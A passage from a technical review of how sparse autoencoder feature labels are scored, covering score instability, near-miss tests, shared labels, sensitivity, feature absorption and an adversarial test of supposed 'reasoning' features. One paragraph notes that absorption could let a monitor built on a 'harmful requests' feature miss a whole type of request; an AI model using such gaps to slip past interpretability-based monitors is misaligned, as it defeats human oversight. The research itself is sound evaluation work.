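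A neuron for French text also fired on French names in other languages, and neurons for programming languages often did not fire inside code comments. Gurnee and colleagues think that random samples and per-token averages will both miss such exceptions if they are rare enough. To find one for the French neuron, someone has to read its strongest examples from parts of the corpus where no French is expected. This is a search for counterexamples, but it covers only text in the corpus.

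### How far the corpus and the draw move a score

For SAE features, the most direct measurements come from van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*. They used SAEs for two language models, Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B, and aimed for about 250 active features in each experiment. They labelled and scored these features repeatedly, changing one part of the procedure at a time. They used 10,000 passages of 32 tokens from each of four corpora: the Pile, the web collection C4, Wikipedia, and computer code from GitHub. In the standard set-up, Gemini Flash wrote a label from the ten passages that activated a feature most strongly, and then scored it. In a separate experiment on the Pile, they drew ten passages at random from the 100 strongest, five times over, with a new label and new scores each time.

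They express stability as an intraclass correlation:

ICC = σ²_between ÷ (σ²_between + σ²_within)

where σ²_between is the variance due to lasting differences between features and σ²_within is the variance of the same feature's score from one condition to the next. At 1, every feature keeps its score. At 0, a feature's score says nothing about what it would get under another condition. Estimates can dip slightly below zero, and van der Ben and colleagues call anything under 0.5 poor. In each cell, the first figure is for Pythia-160M and the second for Apertus-8B.

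| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus | 0.03 / 0.16 | 0.15 / 0.41 | 0.08 / 0.02 | 0.12 / 0.11 |
| Random draw of passages | −0.02 / −0.05 | 0.18 / 0.07 | 0.35 / 0.16 | −0.01 / −0.08 |
| Model that wrote the label | 0.57 / 0.44 | 0.75 / 0.85 | 0.30 / 0.13 | 0.48 / 0.29 |
| Wording of the label | 0.86 / 0.93 | 0.82 / 0.93 | 0.24 / 0.27 | 0.65 / 0.85 |

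Scores varied a great deal with the choice of test passages but hardly changed when a label was reworded and the passages stayed fixed, except on fuzzing. In all five draws, one Pythia feature got nearly the same label, about algebraic equations and variable assignments, but its simulation score ranged from −0.18 to 0.73.

Mean simulation scores over the five random draws were 0.21, 0.27, 0.52, 0.08 and −0.12 on Pythia, and 0.15, 0.21, 0.46, 0.09 and −0.13 on Apertus. Independent random choices for this many features should nearly cancel out, so the means should not rise and fall together in two unrelated models. Something about how the draws were made presumably shifted the scores of all the features together, and the ICC counts such a shared shift as unreliability. Mean detection scores were steady, but those tests were small. With ten firing and ten silent passages, one changed answer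 moves the score by 0.05, about the standard deviation between features.

Shared movements in scores don't affect rankings, but the rankings were unstable too. On Pythia, two draws shared on average fewer than one of their ten best features, whether ranked by simulation, detection or purity. Two wordings of the same labels shared about nine when ranked by detection. Choosing the ten best-labelled features for closer study is therefore largely a matter of luck, at least with tests this small.

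Average scores are much less sensitive to the corpus. Mean detection on Pythia stayed between 0.66 and 0.69 on all four corpora, and Paulo and colleagues had also found that using the SAE's own training data made little difference to their scores. This suits a researcher who wants one number for a whole SAE. But van der Ben and colleagues found that the design of the SAE explained no more than 15% of the variation in any score, and usually far less, while the corpus and the draw together explained most of it in nearly every case.

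If a feature's score changes with the corpus, the feature may be specific to one kind of text rather than badly measured. Van der Ben and colleagues accept this for Wikipedia and code, but they point out that scores were also unstable between the Pile and C4, which they regard as similar. The Pile is more mixed than that suggests. It includes patents, scientific papers and source code, so part of this difference may also reflect the features rather than poor measurement.

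One Apertus feature got a different label on each of four corpora. The label was "Headings, titles, or introductory sections" on the Pile, but it was about physical properties of objects on C4, the attribution of statements on Wikipedia, and assembly language on GitHub. The simulation scores, each measured on the corpus the label came from, were 0.68, 0.77, 0.82 and 0.82. These are good scores, but the labels can't all adequately describe the same feature. Testing the Wikipedia label on GitHub code would be a simple way to expose the conflict.

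Other label changes are less damaging. A Pythia feature had labels about bacteria and disease on three corpora and about computer viruses on the fourth. Van der Ben and colleagues suggest that the feature responds to a broader idea of viruses or infection. If so, all four labels were too narrow, and only comparing corpora could have led anyone to a broader label.

### Features that a corpus cannot test

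If a feature never fires on a corpus, it gets neither a label nor a score. Of the 258 Pythia features that fired at least once on the Pile sample, 43 did not fire on the Wikipedia sample, and only 190 fired on all four. Many of the others fired too rarely for a proper test. A requirement of ten firing passages would have cut the number of usable Apertus features by about half. (These samples were small, at 320,000 tokens per corpus.)

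Larger samples reduce the problem but don't eliminate it. Paulo and colleagues ran an SAE with 131,000 features on 10 million tokens of web text. About 15% of the features never fired, and 30% fired no more than 200 times. On text closer to the SAE's training data, only 1% never fired. Lengthening the web text passages from 256 tokens to the 1,024 used in training reduced the share of features that never fired from 15% to 5%. A smaller SAE with 16,000 features had fewer rare ones, which Paulo and colleagues took to suggest that the larger SAE had learned features specific to particular datasets.

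An average score for an SAE covers only the features that the corpus activates. The features it leaves out are probably the more specialised ones, where a plausible but wrong label would be hardest to notice.

### Labels from the strongest passages

The second gap comes from how passages are chosen for writing the label. Suppose a feature fires strongly on "don't stop" in 6,000 passages and weakly on "won't stop" in 4,000. The 40 strongest passages will all contain "don't stop", so the natural label is "stop after don't". That label has a recall of 0.60, but it gets a perfect score if the test also uses only the strongest passages.

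Stratified sampling avoids this by drawing the same number of passages from each tenth of the ranking by activation strength. With four from each, about 16 of the 40 would contain "won't stop", and the label would almost certainly include it. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues had already written labels from 49 examples across different quantiles in *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), as EleutherAI mentions in its 2024 write-up. EleutherAI compared several ways of choosing the passages. Labels written only from the top of the ranking were narrow and did worse on weaker examples than labels written from the whole range.

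Paulo and colleagues repeated the comparison with more than 500 features and scored each tenth of the ranking separately. Labels written from the strongest passages were better at rejecting text that didn't activate the feature, but less accurate on the other tenths, especially the weakest. Labels written from the whole range also became less accurate as activations weakened, but less steeply. Paulo and colleagues note that a test on strong passages alone would have hidden the difference. Van der Ben and colleagues used such a test. Even their random draws came from the 100 strongest passages, so their results don't cover weak activations.

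Labels written from the whole range of activations score higher partly because of how they are tested. EleutherAI notes that these labels should do better when the test passages also come from the whole range. Stratified sampling can also produce labels too broad to describe anything in particular, like the one about prepositions and articles for the food feature.

Stratified sampling guarantees a spread of activation strengths. But when every tenth of the ranking contains the same number of passages and supplies the same number of examples, each firing passage has the same chance of selection as in a plain random draw, so a context that accounts for 1% of the firings still accounts for about 1% of the examples. Paulo and colleagues indeed found that the two methods gave very similar scores. Stratified sampling also can't find contexts that are missing from the corpus, such as "can't stop"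 if the phrase never appears there.

### Does weak firing count against a label?

On one view, weak firing is mostly interference and a label may ignore it. An SAE has more features than the language model has dimensions, so the feature directions can't all be at right angles. A feature's activation depends on w·x, where w is its row of the SAE's matrix W. If x consists of other features' directions dⱼ with strengths aⱼ, then

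w·x = Σⱼ aⱼ(w·dⱼ)

Each overlap w·dⱼ may be tiny, but their sum can still make the feature fire weakly. Such a firing would have no meaning of its own, and mentioning it would make a label worse.

The other view is that weak firing carries information that the label omits. In the invented example, the firing on "won't stop" is weak but perfectly regular. Gurnee and colleagues found a real case in three neurons in one layer of Pythia-1B. All three fired on the phrase "social security", but each also fired on many unrelated phrases, some of them more strongly, so none would have been labeled "social security" from its strongest examples. Yet the sum of their activations separated the phrase almost perfectly from everything else that the researchers checked. SAEs are meant to separate concepts that share neurons, so this pattern may be less common among SAE features.

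EleutherAI's results by activation strength are compatible with both views. Labels scored lower on weak activations, and EleutherAI concluded that these tend to be less related to the "true" feature. But that conclusion assumes the strong examples show the true pattern, and a label that omits something real would also score badly on weak activations. EleutherAI also reports that the problem was worse for SAEs with fewer features. This fits the second view slightly better, because a small dictionary has to use one feature for several concepts, whereas interference should increase as more directions share the same space.

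Firing on text that looks unrelated isn't good evidence of interference either. EleutherAI describes a feature that fires on assorted function words and punctuation marks with no visible pattern, but clearly makes the model more likely to write "her", "she" and "herself". Someone who judged this feature by its inputs would have dismissed nearly all of its firing as noise.

It would be better to measure how much weak firings contribute to the SAE's reconstruction. A feature with activation h adds h times its direction d. If d has length 1 and is at right angles to the remaining error, removing that contribution raises the squared error by h². Suppose a feature fires 1,000 times with activation 1 and 100 times with activation 10. The weak firings account for half of its total activation but only 9% of the squared error it prevents, which is minor but not negligible. The training penalty also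 discourages useless firing, since every activation adds to the loss. But the SAE uses the same weights for all text, so some useless firing may remain where removing it would reduce accuracy elsewhere.

Reconstruction is only a proxy for the effect on the language model's output. Gurnee and colleagues measured that effect for whole neurons by setting their activations to zero. Doing this to Pythia-70M's French neuron raised its loss on French text by 8%, while doing it to a French neuron in a 6.9-billion-parameter model raised the loss by only 0.2%. These experiments removed strong and weak activations together, so they don't show how much the weak ones contributed. Zeroing only the activations in the weakest tenths of the ranking would isolate their effect. The label could reasonably leave them out if the output hardly changed, but it would be too narrow if the output changed in a consistent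 way.

The choice also affects which score is appropriate. Detection with equal numbers of examples from each tenth gives the weakest firings as much weight as the strongest, which is too harsh if the weak ones are interference. Simulation uses a correlation, so strong activations dominate the score, which is too lenient if the weak ones matter. A researcher can avoid part of the dispute by stating a threshold with the label, so that the label covers only activations above, say, 3. The researcher has to fix the threshold before the test. Otherwise they could raise it each time the label proved too narrow, until the failure no longer counted. A threshold does not always help much. In Huang and colleagues' audit, fitting one to each neuron hardly improved the labels' scores.

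## Do scores separate a label from its near misses?

Text that doesn't activate a feature can show that a label is too broad only if the label covers that text. A random passage about tax law or football doesn't contain "stop", so a scorer rejects it as easily with the label "the word stop" as with the correct one.

When nearly every label rejects the silent passages, the true negative rate is close to 1 whatever the label, and balanced accuracy becomes

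(true positive rate + 1) ÷ 2

Only recall still affects the score, so a wider label can gain by covering more of the firing text and loses nothing by covering too much. In the invented set of "stop" sentences, the feature fires on 50, of which 30 contain "don't" and 20 contain "won't". The table gives an ideal scorer's balanced accuracy, first with random silent text and then with silent sentences such as "the bus stop is round the corner".

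| Label | Random silent text | Silent text containing "stop" |
|---|---|---|
| the word "stop" | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| "stop" after "don't" | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| "stop" after "don't" or "won't" | 1.00 | 1.00 |

On random text, the label that is too broad scores as well as the correct one and better than the one that is too narrow, but on near misses it does no better than guessing.

Researchers were still testing labels against random silent text in 2026. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) scored labels by AUROC, the probability that the scorer rates a random firing passage above a random silent one. With one pair of models writing and scoring the labels, labels for the 100 features with the most influence on Pythia-1.4B's predictions averaged 0.551, where guessing gives 0.5. The average rose to 0.732 after Delisle and Tan changed how they trained the SAE.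 This easy test can therefore find labels that are close to useless and show that one SAE is easier to label than another, but it can't rank labels that all have the right topic.

### Where to find harder text

One source is text on which a similar feature fires. EleutherAI tried this in 2024 as "neighbor scoring". For each feature, the researchers found the ten others whose directions had the highest cosine similarity with its own,

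cos(dᵢ, dⱼ) = dᵢ·dⱼ ÷ (‖dᵢ‖‖dⱼ‖)

and used those features' strongest passages as the silent text in a detection test. Balanced accuracy fell from over 80% to roughly the level of guessing. It recovered as they moved to less similar features.

Part of that fall may come from errors in the answer key. Similar features often fire on the same text, and EleutherAI didn't remove the passages on which the feature under test also fired. A scorer that correctly answers yes to such a passage is marked wrong. But these errors could explain the whole fall only if the feature fired on nearly all of the borrowed passages, so some of the fall is probably real. Measuring how much would require checking the feature's own activation on each passage and keeping only the passages where it is zero.

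Two features with similar directions may not fire on similar text, because the weights that determine when a feature fires are separate from its direction. Their passages may then be too different to make a hard test.

Another approach is to choose silent text by its meaning. In *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations*, Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi (2025) object that machine-written labels tend to be too broad and to ignore features that respond to several unrelated things. They use similarity to find "close negative" sentences, and report that these falsify labels more effectively and expose biases in existing methods. In *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, McCann (2026) says they target the recall bias of detection scoring, the bias in the first column of the table. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) have since tried to falsify reasoning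 features in *Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Reasoning Features in Language Models*.

Ma and colleagues also built labels from separate components and refined the labels over several rounds with a tree-based procedure. They found that both changes improved the labels. Components should help most with a feature like the hypothetical one in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (Zhang and Wang, 2026), which fires on mentions of Socrates and of Los Angeles. A label with two components can name both, whereas a single phrase such as "famous names" would also cover a great deal else.

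EleutherAI suggests searching with a language model's embeddings, lists of numbers that place sentences of similar meaning close together. Such a search can miss sentences that share a word with the original but not a subject. Starting from "please don't stop the music", it might return "keep the song playing", which the label "the word stop" correctly excludes. It would probably not return "the bus stop is round the corner", which a plain text search for "stop" would find.

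The most exact near misses come from changing one element of a passage on which the feature fires. EleutherAI proposes swapping the firing token for a synonym, or having a language model rewrite part of the context. For example, "Please don't stop the music" could become "please do stop the music". If the feature no longer fires, the label "the word stop" is too broad. The sentence could also become "please don't halt the music", and if the feature still fires, any label that requires the word "stop" is too narrow. Each edit changes only one thing, so the result also indicates how to correct the label. But an edit tests only what somebody thought to change, even when a multi-step agent chooses each edit based on the last result.

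*Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) compares prompts that contain a noun with versions that add an adjective, and finds features that fire on the original but not on the longer version. It also scores labels for up to 100 of these features per layer, using randomly chosen text for the examples where the feature doesn't fire. These labels show only a weak tendency to score lower than those of other features. The versions with adjectives would have been a harder test, since a label that describes the noun presumably fits both versions, even though the feature fires only on the original.

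### Harder text as part of the standard test

*Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (2026) includes 658 hard pairs in its regular evaluation. It tests written explanations of a language model's activity on particular inputs, not feature labels, but the design would suit labels too. A judge model answers a question that contrasts the two sources in a pair. It does this with the right explanation, with no explanation, and with the explanation that belongs to the other source. Call the probabilities it gives to the correct answer p_right, p_none and p_other. The evaluation reports

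gain = log(p_right ÷ p_none)

penalty = log(p_none ÷ p_other)

and their sum, log(p_right ÷ p_other), which measures how well the explanations separate the pair.

The sum alone can be misleading because it doesn't show how much the right explanation helps. Suppose p_none is 0.5. One set of explanations gives p_right = 0.9 and p_other = 0.15, and another gives 0.6 and 0.1. In both sets, the right explanation makes the correct answer six times as likely as the other source's explanation does, so the sums are equal. But the right explanation is much more useful to a reader in the first set, where the gain is 0.59, than in the second, where it is 0.18. Most of the second set's separation comes from the wrong explanation misleading the judge.

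The equivalent for feature labels would be a stricter version of Chen's label swap that takes the wrong label from a similar feature. The label "the word stop" might not score higher than the label of a neighbouring feature that fires on "stop" in other phrases.

### When many features have the same label

A neighbour's label can also be word for word the same. McCann calls this descriptive collision, and measured it in labels that researchers had written by hand for an earlier project, *Sparse Feature Circuits*. The 722 features, from SAEs for Gemma 2 2B and Pythia-70M, had only 235 different labels between them, and 82.1% of the features shared a label with at least one other. The label "plural nouns" belonged to 101 features. (McCann's separate totals for the two models, 470 and 277, add up to more than 722, and the one duplicate that he mentions doesn't explain the difference.)

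To measure how far a label narrows down the choice of feature, McCann uses mutual information. With N features, of which nₐ have label a, it is

I = log₂N − Σₐ (nₐ ÷ N) log₂nₐ

The first term is the number of bits needed to identify one feature out of N, here 9.50. The second is the average uncertainty left after reading the label, here 2.85 bits, equivalent to a choice among about seven equally likely features.

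These figures overstate the problem in one respect, because they pool two models and many layers. The "plural nouns" features come from 18 layers, and anyone who looks up a feature already knows its model and layer. The collection is also lopsided, with thirteen of its fifteen most common labels about singular and plural, and McCann acknowledges that many of the Gemma features come from the same conceptual region. The ten features labelled "she" are better evidence, since they are all in one layer and one component of the network. The figures are too low in another respect, because they count "promotes plural verbs", "predicts plural verbs" and "promotes plural verb forms" as three different labels.

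McCann expects machine-written labels to collide even more often than human ones, but hasn't measured this. Exact matches may not be more common, because the human labels average three words and machine-written ones are often longer.

According to McCann, detection scores can't reveal collisions. If features f and g have the same label and fire on exactly the same passages in the test set, they must get the same score, because the score depends only on the label and on which passages activate the feature. McCann calls this result "trivial in form". Firing on exactly the same passages is a strong assumption, but McCann argues that features with the same label will tend to fire on similar text and get similar scores.

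McCann allows that a label shared by several features may be accurate for each of them without identifying any one. That is possible if the label only describes what the firing passages have in common. For example, the human labellers added notes such as "algebra contexts" and "scientific contexts" to some of the "plural nouns" features. "Fires on plural nouns" is true of both kinds of feature, in the sense that everything they fire on is a plural noun.

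Scoring treats the label as a stricter claim, that the feature fires on plural nouns and stays silent on everything else. Two features in the same layer can then both fit the label only if they fire on the same inputs. If one fires in algebra and the other in scientific writing, the label is too broad for at least one of them, and probably for both. A test with plural nouns from cookery and sport would show that. Shared labels like this are ordinary cases of a label being too broad, which tests on random silent text miss. The labellers seem to have known about some of them, because 39 of the 70 features with notes have hedges such as "mostly" or "except".

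If two features fire on exactly the same inputs, the same label can be right for both, and no further text will separate them. They may still have different effects on the model's output, which a researcher could measure by intervening. They may also be duplicates, a problem that better labels can't fix. Zhang and Wang regard distinct features with nearly identical directions as a fault in the SAE, and found more of this redundancy among the features that account for the largest share of activation.

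McCann proposes a discrimination score to catch the features that differ. For each feature f, McCann selects k others that fire on much the same text, as measured by Jaccard similarity (the number of passages that activate both features divided by the number that activate either). For each of these features g, McCann then draws pairs of passages, one that activates only f and one that activates only g. A judge rates both passages using f's label, and the score is the share of pairs in which the passage that activates f gets the higher rating. "Plural nouns" would score about 0.5 for the algebra feature when g is the scientific one.

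This avoids the errors in EleutherAI's answer key, because the passages drawn for g never activate f. McCann estimates that, with eight neighbours and four pairs for each, the test takes roughly 32 times as much compute as a single detection score. McCann has not yet tried it on real labels. The test also can't compare a specialised feature f with a general feature g that contains it, because g fires wherever f does and so no passage activates only f.

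McCann also suggests a method that takes less computation, which is to divide a label's detection score by the number of features that share the label. A score of 0.95 for "plural nouns" would become 0.009. This seems too crude to be useful. It penalises a correct label because features in other layers share it, and a pipeline could avoid the penalty by rewording its labels slightly.

### Silence on text that should activate the feature

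Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, test features on new text that ought to activate them, rather than on near misses. For each feature, they collect 15 firing examples from 2 million tokens of text, taking the ten strongest and drawing five more with a preference for strong activations. Each example is the firing token with ten tokens on either side. GPT-4.1 mini then writes ten new texts like these examples. The feature's sensitivity is the share of the new texts on which it fires.

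The model that writes the texts isn't given a label. In early trials, adding an automatic label to the prompt made the new texts less likely to activate the feature, and Tian and colleagues think this was because some labels were too general. *SAEExplainer* (2026) gives an example of such a label. Neuronpedia's label for one feature was about web development instructions, and texts written from it didn't activate the feature, while texts written from a label about the programming language Dart activated it strongly. The example was chosen to showcase a new labelling method, and it doesn't establish that the Dart label covers everything the feature responds to.

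Tian and colleagues applied their test to a million-feature SAE for Gemma 2 2B. Most features did well. Of the 1,347 that scored at least 0.9 on SAEBench's detection test, 82 had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, and 23 had 0.2 or less. Those 82 are only 6% of the high-scoring group, although they write that "many interpretable features have poor sensitivity". Detection scores and sensitivity were weakly correlated, at 0.24.

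The true share could well be higher, because the test excludes many features. Tian and colleagues left out features that fired too rarely to supply 15 examples, and features that stopped firing on more than 10% of their examples when the examples were cut to about 21 tokens. They did this so that a low score would reflect the feature and not the cutting, but it removed 79% of the 10,000 features they had sampled, including those that depend on a long context.

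A feature might also fail to activate because the new texts are bad. To check this, Tian and colleagues showed human raters a feature's firing examples together with one further text, without revealing where it came from. The raters judged 79% of the 62 new texts that had failed to activate their feature indistinguishable from the examples, compared with 83% of real firing texts. They rated all 16 texts written for a different feature as weakly related or unrelated. The new texts also weren't close copies of the examples. A new text and an example shared a run of five or more tokens in about 3.1% of comparisons, compared with 3.7% for two examples.

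This is good evidence that the texts fit the pattern a person would see in the examples. It doesn't prove that the feature misses part of its concept, because the person may have seen the wrong pattern. If all 15 examples for the "stop" feature contained "don't stop" or "won't stop", a careless reader might accept "the bus stop" as fitting the pattern. The distinction matters less for checking a label, because in both cases a label that describes the apparent pattern covers text on which the feature doesn't activate.

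Sensitivity also fell as SAEs got larger. For Gemma 2 2B, SAEs with 65,000 features averaged 0.92 to 0.94, and those with a million averaged 0.85 to 0.87. The trend held across seven SAE designs. Puri and colleagues' clarity scores had also fallen with size, but those scores depended on the labels. Tian and colleagues measured sensitivity without labels, so the wording of labels can't explain their result.

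Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, attribute some of these missed activations to competition between features. They studied TopK SAEs, which keep the k highest-scoring features for each token and set the rest to zero. When they paraphrased a text, features that had barely ranked in the top k often lost their place to others. Features closest to the cutoff dropped out 94.1% of the time, and those furthest above it 0.6%. Raising k from 32 to 128 lowered the average sensitivity of the rarer features from 0.645 to 0.497, while making the SAE larger had little effect.

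Tian and colleagues had found the opposite for k, with higher sensitivity in SAEs that keep more features active. The studies differ in their texts and features, so both may be right. Huang, Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that a paraphrase is a questionable test for some features. A feature for the word "stop" should not activate when "halt" replaces it. But when a feature fails to activate because of competition from other features, no description of the text alone can predict the failure exactly, because it depends on how strongly those other features respond.

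### Feature absorption

Competition between features can also leave a permanent gap in where a feature fires. In feature absorption, which Chanin and colleagues described in 2024, a general feature does not fire on certain inputs because a more specific feature fires instead. Tian and colleagues give the example of a "math" feature that does not fire where an "algebra" feature does. For a "starts with S" feature, the gap may be a single word.

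The penalty in SAE training can lead a feature to miss tokens that fit its label. Suppose the model represents the token "snake" as p + s, where p stands for "starts with S" and s for everything else about the word. Let p and s have length 1 and be at right angles, and let all the SAE's directions have length 1. The SAE could rebuild "snake" with a "starts with S" feature in direction p and another feature in direction s, each with activation 1, for a penalty of 2λ. It could also use a single "snake" feature in direction (p + s)/√2 with activation √2, for a penalty of about 1.41λ. Both options rebuild "snake" exactly, so training favours the single feature because its penalty is lower. The "starts with S" feature then doesn't activate on "snake".

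The label "tokens that start with S" is now too broad by one word. A correct label would have to list the exception, which depends on the other features this SAE has learned. A labeler can't infer the exception from the examples where the feature fires. Testing ten new texts may not reveal it either. If other features have absorbed 5% of S-tokens, there is a 60% chance (0.95¹⁰) that ten randomly chosen S-tokens will include none of the absorbed ones.

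EleutherAI's neighbour method looks more promising here. The "snake" and "starts with S" features have a cosine similarity of 1/√2, or about 0.71, while random directions in a space of thousands of dimensions have a similarity near zero. The "snake" feature would probably be among the nearest neighbours, so the method would probably find its strongest passages, which are the ones that contradict the label.

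It's unclear how often absorption is the reason a feature fails to activate. If it were the main cause of low sensitivity, features with a very similar neighbour should tend to be less sensitive, but Tian and colleagues found almost no correlation (0.06). Absorption may stop a feature from activating on only a few words, too few to affect a score based on ten texts.

Absorption remains an open problem. In *Tree SAE*, Cao, Nhat and colleagues (2026) try to reduce it by learning general and specific features as a hierarchy. Earlier methods looked for pairs in which the specific feature fires only when the general one does. Cao and colleagues show that this often matches unrelated concepts, and it would miss fully absorbed cases, where the specific feature fires exactly when the general one is silent. Progress is also hard to measure. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin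 audited the metrics in SAEBench, a suite that includes an absorption test. Two other metrics failed outright, and the rest varied more than expected when Chanin rescored the same SAE with a different random seed.

Whether such gaps matter depends on how someone uses the label. For a researcher browsing a dictionary, "tokens that start with S" is a good description even though the feature doesn't activate on "snake". The gap is more serious in Tian and colleagues' example of a "harmful requests" feature. If a more specific feature has absorbed one type of harmful request, a monitor that relies on the general feature will miss that whole type, even though every passage that activates the general feature may fit its label.

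## What happens when someone sets out to break a label?

Most of the tests described so far use text collected without a particular label in mind. In a deliberate search, a researcher starts from the label and looks for text that would prove it wrong. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) ran such a search against the label "reasoning" in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*

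Language models often solve hard problems by writing out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, and several groups have looked for SAE features that track this process. Galichin, Dontsov and colleagues (2026), in *I Have Covered All the Bases Here*, report that amplifying such features raised performance on reasoning benchmarks by 2.2% and made the written reasoning 20.5% longer. Ma and colleagues suspected that many of these features respond to how reasoning is worded. Chains of thought are full of phrases such as "First, I need to", so a feature that detects these phrases will look as if it detects reasoning.

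They set three conditions for a genuine reasoning feature. It has to fire reliably on reasoning in many domains and much less on other text. It must not fire on text that merely contains phrases common in reasoning. Its activation should stay about the same when someone rewords the reasoning without changing the logic. Their definition of reasoning includes logical deduction, counterfactual reasoning and deliberative planning.

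### Choosing candidates by contrast

Ma and colleagues found their candidates the way earlier researchers had, by comparing activations on two kinds of text. They took 1,000 chains of thought and 1,000 ordinary passages from the Pile, cut each to 64 tokens, and recorded every feature's highest activation in each passage. They then ranked the features by Cohen's d, the difference between two averages in units of the typical spread:

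d = (mean on reasoning − mean on ordinary text) ÷ pooled standard deviation

The 100 features with the largest d became the candidates. The main experiments cover two sizes of Gemma 3 at three layers each and a DeepSeek model at one layer. Ma and colleagues ran each combination of model and layer with two sets of reasoning text, one of hard mathematics problems and one of general questions, which makes 14 configurations.

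Even on sampled text, these candidates separated reasoning from ordinary writing only weakly. In one configuration, Ma and colleagues also picked the 100 best features by AUROC, and the average was only 0.667, meaning that a random chain of thought activated the feature more strongly than a random ordinary passage about two times in three. The selection also depended heavily on which reasoning text was used. In each Gemma 3 layer, only 11 to 32 of the 100 candidates were the same for both sets of reasoning text, although a feature for reasoning in general should appear in both lists.

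So a sampled test already gave reason to doubt the label. It couldn't show what the features respond to instead, because reasoning and its stock phrases nearly always occur together in these sets. Finding out requires text that contains one without the other.

Ma and colleagues also offer a mathematical reason why an SAE might favour the phrases. Suppose a stock phrase always adds the same direction to the model's activity, with strength 1. The reasoning itself varies from problem to problem, so its activity, also of total strength 1, is spread at random over m other directions. If all these directions are at right angles and make up the dictionary, the SAE's usual objective, ‖x − z‖² + λ‖z‖₁, moves every activation toward zero by λ/2 and removes any that are smaller than that. The expected share of the reasoning's squared size that survives is at most

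2φ(u) ÷ u, with u = λ√m ÷ 2

where φ is the standard normal density. For λ = 0.5 and m = 100, that is 1.4%, while the phrase keeps 0.75², or 56%. The calculation shows that a penalty on activations can preserve a cue and discard the process that the cue accompanies. It assumes that the activity behind reasoning is spread thinly over many directions, though, and nobody has established that for real models.

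### Inserting a few words into ordinary text

Ma and colleagues first tested each candidate mechanically. They listed the tokens and short phrases with the highest average activation, then inserted a few of them into ordinary 64-token passages. They tried eight insertion methods, such as putting three tokens at the start or scattering them through the passage. They compared 500 altered passages with 500 unaltered ones and classified the feature by the largest of the eight effects.

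In the 14 main configurations, 45% to 90% of the candidates responded. The abstract of *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* gives this range for 22 configurations, but in two additional models, Gemma 2 2B and 9B, only 43% responded on the general questions.

The threshold for counting a candidate as having responded was low, a shift of only d = 0.2. If activations followed a bell curve with equal spread in both groups, an altered passage would then produce a higher activation than an unaltered one only 56% of the time. At d = 0.8, which Ma and colleagues call a large effect, it would do so 71% of the time. With the mathematics problems, 83% of the candidates in Llama 3.1 8B met the lower threshold and 37% met the higher one. In Gemma 2 2B, 56% met the lower threshold and only 2% met the higher one.

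With 500 passages in each group, a shift of 0.2 is about three standard errors, so few of these results are due to luck, even allowing for the choice of the best of eight attempts. But a small shift in an average doesn't show that the inserted words account for the feature. For one Gemma 3 configuration, Ma and colleagues report a mean activation of 417 on ordinary text, 550 after the insertion and 558 on reasoning, which they describe as parity. The medians are 26, 69 and 144, so the insertion closed about a third of the gap between medians. The means presumably match because of a few very large values.

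### Having a language model write the tests

Ma and colleagues called the remaining candidates context-dependent and examined up to 20 of them per configuration. For each feature, they gave Gemini 3 Pro the tokens and phrases that activated it most, and some of the passages that activated it most strongly, with the activation on each token. Gemini proposed what pattern the feature detects. It then wrote five ordinary passages that contained the pattern, meant to activate the feature, and five paraphrases of reasoning that avoided the pattern, meant to keep the feature inactive.

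Ma and colleagues ran all ten passages through the model under test. If M is the feature's highest activation on the reasoning text, the thresholds were

fires: activation above τ = 0.5M

silent: activation below 0.1τ = 0.05M

A passage in between counted as neither, so the result does not depend on the dispute over weak firing. The search stopped when Gemini had three successes of each kind, or after ten rounds. Gemini then wrote a final description of the feature and decided whether it was a genuine reasoning feature.

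The paper treats the feature as the predictor, so it uses "false positives" for the ordinary passages that activate the feature. For the label "reasoning", these passages are evidence that the label is too narrow, and the paraphrases that don't activate the feature are evidence that the label is too broad.

In one example, the passages that most strongly activated feature 4010 in Gemma 3 4B were chains of thought about small sums, such as how many marbles Olivia has.

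| Passage written by Gemini | Reasoning? | Feature 4010 |
|---|---|---|
| "First, I need to unlock the front door", then remarks about an old lock and a long trip | no | fires |
| "First, I need to wipe the table", then remarks about crumbs and a messy kitchen | no | fires |
| "First, I need to put on my heavy coat", then remarks about the cold | no | fires |
| Olivia has 7 marbles and finds 2, which makes 9 | yes | silent |
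| 9 cookies divided among 3 friends gives 3 each | yes | silent |
| Lily has 6 stamps and loses 1, which leaves 5 | yes | silent |

Gemini concluded that the feature detects the phrase "First, I need to" and fires on the word "I". The activation was about 677 whether the phrase introduced a calculation or a chore.

None of the 248 features that Ma and colleagues examined qualified as a genuine reasoning feature, and the result was the same in Llama 3.1 8B and the two Gemma 2 models. The search for counterexamples was usually short. Of the 153 features for which they report the number of rounds, 31% needed one round, 44% needed two, and only three used all ten.

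### Could any feature have passed?

For feature 4010, the evidence against "reasoning" is hard to dispute. The result for all 248 features is harder to interpret because Ma and colleagues include no control, which would be a feature with a well-supported label that should survive the same procedure. If such a feature also failed, the score of 0 out of 248 would be better evidence about the procedure than about reasoning.

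The stopping rule makes this a serious possibility. Ten rounds give Gemini 50 attempts of each kind, and it needs only three successes of each. Suppose a label is good enough that each attempt to break it has a 10% chance of succeeding. The chance of at least three successes in 50 attempts is 89%, and the chance of reaching three for both kinds is 79%, so most labels of that quality would fail.

The number of rounds is better evidence than the number of survivors. If a label were right nine times out of ten on hard text, Gemini's attempts to break it would succeed 10% of the time, and it would find three counterexamples of each kind within two rounds only about 0.5% of the time. It did so for 75% of the features with reported rounds, which corresponds to a success rate of roughly 40% if all attempts were equally likely to work. The label "reasoning" was therefore much easier to break than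 a label with 90% accuracy on hard text.

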